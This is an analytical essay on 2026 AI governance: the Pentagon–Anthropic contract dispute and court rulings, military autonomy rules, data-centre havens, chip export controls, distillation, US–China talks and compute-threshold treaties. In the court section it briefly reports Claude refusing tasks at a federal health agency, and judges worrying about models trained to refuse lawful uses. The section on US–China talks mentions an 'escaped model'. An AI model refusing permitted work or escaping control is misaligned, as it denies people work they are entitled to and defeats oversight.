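Three days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced that Germany would build terminals to import liquefied gas by ship. In May, parliament passed a law to get them built faster. The law required officials to skip the environmental impact assessment for floating terminals if faster approval would help with a gas shortage. It also cut the time for the public to inspect plans from a month to a week, and sent lawsuits straight to the country's highest administrative court.

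The first terminal, at Wilhelmshaven, opened on December 17, 2022. Builders finished its jetty in 194 days, and the whole project took less than ten months from Scholz's speech, compared with the usual estimate of about five years for planning and building such a terminal. Environmental groups objected to the chlorinated water that the terminal discharged into the sea, but they didn't stop it.

The law was only part of the reason Germany built the terminal quickly. A floating terminal, which is a ship moored at a jetty, takes less time to install than storage tanks on land. The Netherlands, where the German law didn't apply, opened one in September 2022, though it also hurried the permits. The energy company Uniper had dropped an earlier plan for Wilhelmshaven because too few customers wanted to book capacity. In 2022 the German government supplied the money and the demand as well as the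 permits, much as the US government had for Covid vaccines.

### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

The military was using Claude before the dispute began. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a two-year agreement from July 2025 worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

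In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Amodei wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do. In January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

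| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree |
| February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses |
| February 27 | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announces that the company is a "supply chain risk" |
| March 3 | Hegseth signs the formal designation |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
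| August 27 | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | The Washington appeals court rules for the department |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security, although the other threat was to treat it as a danger. The administration had apparently dropped the idea by February 27, according to Lawfare, so nobody knows whether the Act could force a developer to change its terms or retrain a model.

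Hegseth's announcement went much further than the formal designation. He said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supply the computers Anthropic uses, both have military contracts. Enforced literally, the order could have stopped most of Anthropic's research, which no copyright suit or AI law has come close to doing. The government later conceded in court that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the order.

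### Two courts, two answers

The department had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by 2–1 |
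| Position in late November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, with the rehearing request undecided |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond and misread a law aimed at covert sabotage. She noted that the official whose memo justified the designation emailed Anthropic on March 4, a day after Hegseth signed it, to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

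The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit rejected similar complaints in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. It accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that motive didn't matter under the second law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

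The judges also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has. Lin found that the two limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic can't see how the department uses Claude or alter a model after delivery. The appeals court pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and could train a later version to enforce the contract. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited refusals at a federal health agency, but that agency had been using the ordinary commercial model. The majority's worry is therefore mostly about what a future model might do. That is a real possibility, though the department tests each new model before using it.

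Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the armed forces can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin said the department was free to do. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer made the same point to the appeals court, and the government's lawyer replied that the government had to act quickly and feared "new red lines".

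Judges gave the government more latitude because the country was fighting. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation. It contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judicial interference during a military conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On November 18 the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

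### Law or company policy?

US law didn't clearly forbid either of the uses that Anthropic refused to allow. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons. The Constitution and several statutes restrict surveillance of Americans, but agencies have bought location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. AI could combine such records into detailed profiles of millions of people. Anthropic's terms were therefore stricter than the law, and allowing "all lawful uses" would have removed the extra restrictions.

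A supplier's restriction binds the armed forces only while they need that supplier. In September the Department of Defense was preparing to finish moving its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to others by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The change took about seven months, and there is no sign that it slowed military AI much.

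But the replacements may have limits too. OpenAI published principles in July under which its defence contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is unclear from the principles whether the contracts are worded as strictly as Anthropic's. If every leading developer insisted on similar terms, the department would have to accept them, build its own models or try to compel the developers.

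Anthropic could afford to refuse because its defence agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about what the company took in every 27 hours in the first half of 2026. The wider ban on contractors was a more serious threat, and Anthropic told the court it could cost billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A start-up with one large military customer would have found it much harder to refuse.

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic throughout. News outlets reported in April that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using the company's Mythos model. On December 3 White House officials met Anthropic and five other companies about their safety commitments (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

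### Rules for autonomous weapons

The Defense Department's main rule on autonomous weapons is its own Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review many new systems before development and again before use. Some defensive weapons are exempt from that review, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles under human supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military needs, but can't waive the separate check that a weapon is legal.

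The department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress, so the directive slows development only as much as military leaders want. They now want more autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that the Pentagon was creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts, with a target start date of October 1, 2027 set in an internal memo of November 30.

International rules are further away. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026 to start drafting them. Experts have two years to produce a text, so the new command could be running for a year before they finish. Governments haven't decided whether the rules will be binding. The Science Diplomat reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement and that Russia also resisted binding rules. The conference decides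 by consensus, so any member can block the result.

### Limits that armies have kept

Some military restrictions have lasted for decades. The main powers in Europe held large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War but didn't use it against one another on the battlefield, and each expected the others to retaliate if it did. Japan did use gas in China, which couldn't respond in kind. In 1995 countries banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies had come to rely on them. The ban has largely held, and armies have many other ways to disable a soldier.

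In 1969 President Nixon ended American research on offensive biological weapons, and a treaty banning such weapons took effect in 1975. This is the closest precedent for an army giving up a whole line of research. But the United States kept its nuclear weapons, so it had another way to deter an attack. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed thousands of scientists. A secret AI project might be just as hard to detect, at least if it used computers in existing data centres.

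Countries can also abandon legal limits when they feel more threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine they decided they might need such mines. All five left between December 2025 and February 2026, after giving notice, as the treaty allowed. Autonomous weapons seem more like mines than like blinding lasers, because armies already consider drones extremely useful and a country without them could lose a war.

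### Who else benefits?

Military demand usually removes barriers for military projects, but not for civilian ones. The Navy's sonar exemption did not cover oil companies that wanted to survey the same waters, and fighters could fly at supersonic speeds over the United States while airliners could not. If the Air Force built a data centre for its own use, a neighbouring company would still need an air permit and might also wait longer for equipment. If a factory made 100 large transformers a year and the government gave 20 of them to defence projects, civilian customers would have to share the other 80.

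Energy is the main exception, because soldiers and civilians depend on the same supply. In April 2025 Trump cited national security when he exempted dozens of privately owned coal plants for two years from new limits on toxic pollution. Germany tried to speed up renewable energy projects as well as gas projects. In July 2022 its parliament declared that renewable energy served public security, which gave wind farms more weight against competing interests such as landscape protection. Approvals for onshore wind farms roughly tripled between 2022 and 2024, although other reforms contributed.

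AI companies could benefit in a similar way, because the same model can write civilian software and plan a cyberattack. A government that helps a military supplier get electricity sooner also speeds up that company's commercial research. But the government may then want to control the results. Chatterji and Murray (2025) find in *How Geopolitics is Changing the Economics of Innovation* that governments increasingly try to control important technologies instead of encouraging them to spread. A developer could get its electricity sooner but have more trouble selling its best model abroad.

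## Does the work move abroad, and can rival states agree to restrain it?

Shulman argues that one permissive country could undermine everyone else's barriers, but that depends on restricted work moving there. AI companies have moved some computing abroad, but mostly to find electricity and money. The clearest example of work moving because of a rule is Chinese developers renting American chips in South-East Asia. The United States took about three years to act against it.

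### Data centres in the Gulf

The largest AI campus planned outside the United States is near Abu Dhabi. Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026* reports that it would eventually use five gigawatts, starting with a one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* reports that the first 200 megawatts were nearly finished in October 2026. American developers started 200 megawatts of new capacity about every two days that summer.

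The UAE's main attractions are electricity and speed. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (The National, 2026) explains that state-backed bodies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together, while an American developer can wait years for a grid connection. But the UAE doesn't have enough spare electricity for the whole campus, which at full load would use about a quarter as much as the country consumed in 2025. Emirati money also helps, since a state fund was among the first investors in OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States.

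None of these accounts mentions lighter AI regulation, and a developer leaving America would escape few rules, because no federal law requires approval to train a model. American permits may still be part of the reason work moves abroad, since they lengthen the wait for electricity.

The UAE also needed US permission to import advanced chips. A rule that President Biden issued in January 2025 would have limited it to a third or a quarter of the computing power in the deal that President Trump later negotiated. Trump dropped the rule, and the preliminary deal allowed up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, four-fifths of them for American companies.

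A haven for AI development also has to be physically safe. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in an April video Iran's military named the Stargate UAE data centre campus as a target. The National cites a Reuters report that the UAE was redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites, with underground facilities and air defences. Each site would need its own grid connection, and splitting up the chips can make large training runs less efficient. According to Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, the estimated cost had already risen by half to more than $30 billion before the strikes.

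### Data centres in orbit

On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's plan to launch up to a million satellites carrying AI computers. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that SpaceX gave rising demand for computing and the strain on electricity and water supplies as its reasons. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes the plan as a way to avoid zoning and permit fights.

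But SpaceX has tried to avoid environmental review. In 2025 it joined other satellite operators in asking the FCC to exempt them from federal environmental law, arguing that space is outside US territory, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Satellite Operators Urge FCC to Exempt Them From NEPA Review* (2025). When the FCC approved SpaceX's data-center satellites, it dismissed environmental objections as outside its authority, KIOS's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) reports. Data centers in orbit could therefore escape some regulation, although SpaceX still needed the FCC's prior approval, which took about nine months.

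Orbital data centres won't provide an escape soon. SpaceX has until November 2033 to operate its first satellite under its FCC licence. Its first design carries 120 kilowatts of computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. At that size, one gigawatt would take more than 8,000 satellites. Google's test satellite, launched in October, has four chips. Heat is also difficult to get rid of in a vacuum. The astrophysicist Adam Becker told KIOS that the full plan is "a fantasy".

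### Rules that follow the customer

Moving a laboratory abroad doesn't exempt a company from rules on sales. Companies can run early drug trials in China, but they still need FDA approval to sell the drugs in America. Europe's data protection, competition and AI laws also apply to foreign companies with European customers, so a company can avoid them only by staying out of the European market.

Several AI developers have temporarily kept products out of the European Union. Google launched its Bard chatbot there in July 2023, two months after most other countries, because of questions from the Irish data protection regulator. Apple cited competition law when it held back its AI features, which reached European iPhones about five months after American ones. Meta's AI assistant arrived in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch. Meta has gone further with models that handle images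 as well as text. Its licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, doesn't let companies based in the EU use such models. These decisions delayed or blocked access for European customers, but there is no sign that they slowed the developers' own research.

The best evidence on exit concerns phone apps. Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, about a third of the apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half over the following quarters. Using a model of how developers decide whether to launch an app, the researchers estimate that the law would reduce app use by about a third in the long run.

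The law covered almost any app with European users, so there was no unaffected group of similar apps to compare, and other changes to Google's store may explain some of the fall. But a drop that large is hard to dismiss. Most app developers are small, and many would rather quit than pay for legal advice. Google, by contrast, waited two months and then launched Bard. Strict rules in a rich market are therefore more likely to reduce the number of small AI companies than to drive away the leading ones.

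### Chips, security and sales

The United States has repeatedly changed direction on chip export controls, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules* and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describe.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It adds more chips, and covers Chinese-owned companies abroad |
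| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its best |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Officials approve nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies |
| November 17, 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the licensed chips |
| November 19, 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the H200 sales to China, arguing that a ban would push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei. The administration allowed the sales but capped them at half of Nvidia's US sales of the chip and imposed a 25% tariff.

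Then China blocked most of the H200 chips. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In early November about 600,000 were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports (聯合新聞網, 2026, *美中審批卡關 輝達推動H200晶片銷中相關時間軸*). Beijing wants its companies to use Chinese chips, and it kept a barrier that was slowing its own developers during a technology race because it feared depending on a rival.

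Washington tightened its AI chip rules again partly because of a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting chips to China. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes the Commerce Department as "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026) points out that voters had also just shown their unhappiness with the AI industry in the midterms. The announcement from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed.

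### How Chinese developers got round the rules

American rules kept Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but the companies could apparently still rent them. Data centres multiplied in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which became leading importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Those countries had other attractions, but the timing and the customers make the American rules the most likely cause, which fits Shulman's haven argument.

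The November rule is meant to stop it by requiring any data centre in the world to get a licence before giving a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing capacity (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains the calculation). That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26, so the limit would rule out the biggest training runs.

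The limit would do less to stop a company from running many AI researchers at once, because it applies to a single data centre or several linked ones. Copies of a finished model can work separately, so a company might rent just under the limit in each of ten unconnected data centres.

The government can also punish countries that tolerate evasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens them with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. But the legal basis is open to challenge, because the bureau used to advise that export controls didn't cover renting out computing power, and it had asked Congress for a new law to cover it.

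Early signs suggest that the rule will slow Chinese developers. Moonshot, a Beijing developer that relies on overseas data centres, expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to all of them, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its rival Z.AI may not release its next flagship until 2027. These forecasts come from anonymous insiders. Moonshot is already looking for computing capacity in Europe, but the same rule applies there. Some operators have until February 17, 2027, to get licences, and officials will decide case by case, so the rule could still prove lenient.

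It is harder to say how much the controls slowed China before November, because nobody can observe whether China would have drawn level without them. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* describes Chinese developers as getting steadily closer to their American rivals after four years of restrictions. Some developers had chips that the controls were supposed to keep from them. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology, including AI servers, to China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that researchers have also found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy.

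Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. At METR's doubling time, the length of tasks that leading models can complete grows more than fivefold in nine months. Huawei's chips might eventually fill the gap. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 the critical year for showing whether Chinese hardware can handle long training runs.

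### The dispute over distillation

A developer short of chips can also benefit from someone else's computing through distillation, which involves sending a stronger model a huge number of questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and blamed companies including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot denies that distillation explains its Kimi K3 model, and credits changes to the model's design.

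Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. Those terms are hard to enforce against a company in Beijing, so the two developers rely on detecting and blocking it. The Business Times' sources say this has delayed both Z.AI and Moonshot. It has also led Moonshot to switch to distilling models from Google and Meta. Blocking by two companies is a weak restraint if others leave their models open to distillation.

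Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mostly slows updates to existing models, while losing computing power delays the large training runs needed for new ones. If he is right, distillation can reduce the need for chips but not eliminate it.

### What the two governments have agreed

A haven matters less if the main rivals agree to restrain themselves. The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, and have discussed it at two summits since.

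| Event in 2026 | What came out of it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Washington summit, September | A channel for AI incidents, and talks on risks and benefits | A start date for the channel, and a definition of an incident |
| Paris Call, November 9 | Outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents | Deadlines, common risk limits, and the United States and China |
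| Shenzhen summit, November 19 | A promise of more cooperation on AI | A written limit on anything |
| UN appeal, November 23 | A request for a global framework within a year | Any government's commitment |

None of this obliges anyone to slow down. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) says the two sides haven't said what information they would share through the channel. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

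Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the leaders agreed in Shenzhen that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Like the UN negotiations in Geneva, it also concerns weapons and would not restrict research. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the chip rule had come out only days before the talks and that China was threatening countermeasures.

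Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call. The Next Web reported that the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta. The UN appeal came from Secretary-General António Guterres, who can ask governments for independent oversight but can't impose it.

The talks could still be useful. A government that hears quickly about an escaped model is less likely to mistake it for an attack, and officials who have dealt with an incident together might find it easier to negotiate a limit.

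### What an enforceable limit would need

Nuclear inspections show what such a limit requires. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and it aims to detect a loss of that size within about a month for the most readily usable material. Inspectors can measure the material and have the right to do so, and the agency can report a violator to the UN Security Council.

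The November chip rule includes a computing threshold, checks on customers, and trade penalties, which roughly match what a joint limit between rival states would need. But the rule works because the United States controls the supply of the chips, and it restricts only the other side. Under a joint limit, the United States would have to let outsiders inspect its data centres too. Trump told reporters in September that the leader in a race doesn't "open it up", and claimed that the United States was at least a year ahead.

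Governments have usually decided which models to regulate by counting the computing operations used to train them. EU rules presume that a model is especially risky above 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 applies above 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended such thresholds only as a first filter to find models that deserve closer examination. Training computation was then a fairly good guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says that when the EU drafted its law, 90 to 99% of that computation went into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of text. Developers now get much of a model's improvement from later stages and from data written by other models.

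In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which showed how much weaker training compute had become as a guide to capability. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold can miss capable models and that the company has recommended 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A lower threshold creates more work for inspectors, since Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028.

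The limit on training compute would also need to keep falling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would need only 10^25 about 15 months from now, and 750 H100s could then train it in a year. The chip rule's threshold would need regular cuts as well.

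In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), one reader wrote that Anthropic's figures are bad news for any treaty that relies on monitoring large clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous. Another replied that Anthropic had said "most", so its best models may have used more than 10^26.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring pretraining loss instead. Loss shows how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Developers would agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but thought the measure inadequate. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with their scores on an index of general ability.

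| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a much more capable model. Kaplan would add tests of finished models, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors working inside the companies. These checks would catch more, but they require far more trust between rivals than counting chips does, because China and the United States would each have to let foreigners test their best models.

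It may be better to count a country's chips than the operations in one training run, because accelerated R&D needs many chips even when training takes little computation. But if algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, two countries that froze their stocks of chips would still get six times as much out of them after a year. To cancel that out, they would have to switch off five-sixths of their remaining chips every year. Progress in algorithms would probably slow under a freeze, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, so the cuts could be smaller. They would still be large enough that each government would want proof the other was making them.
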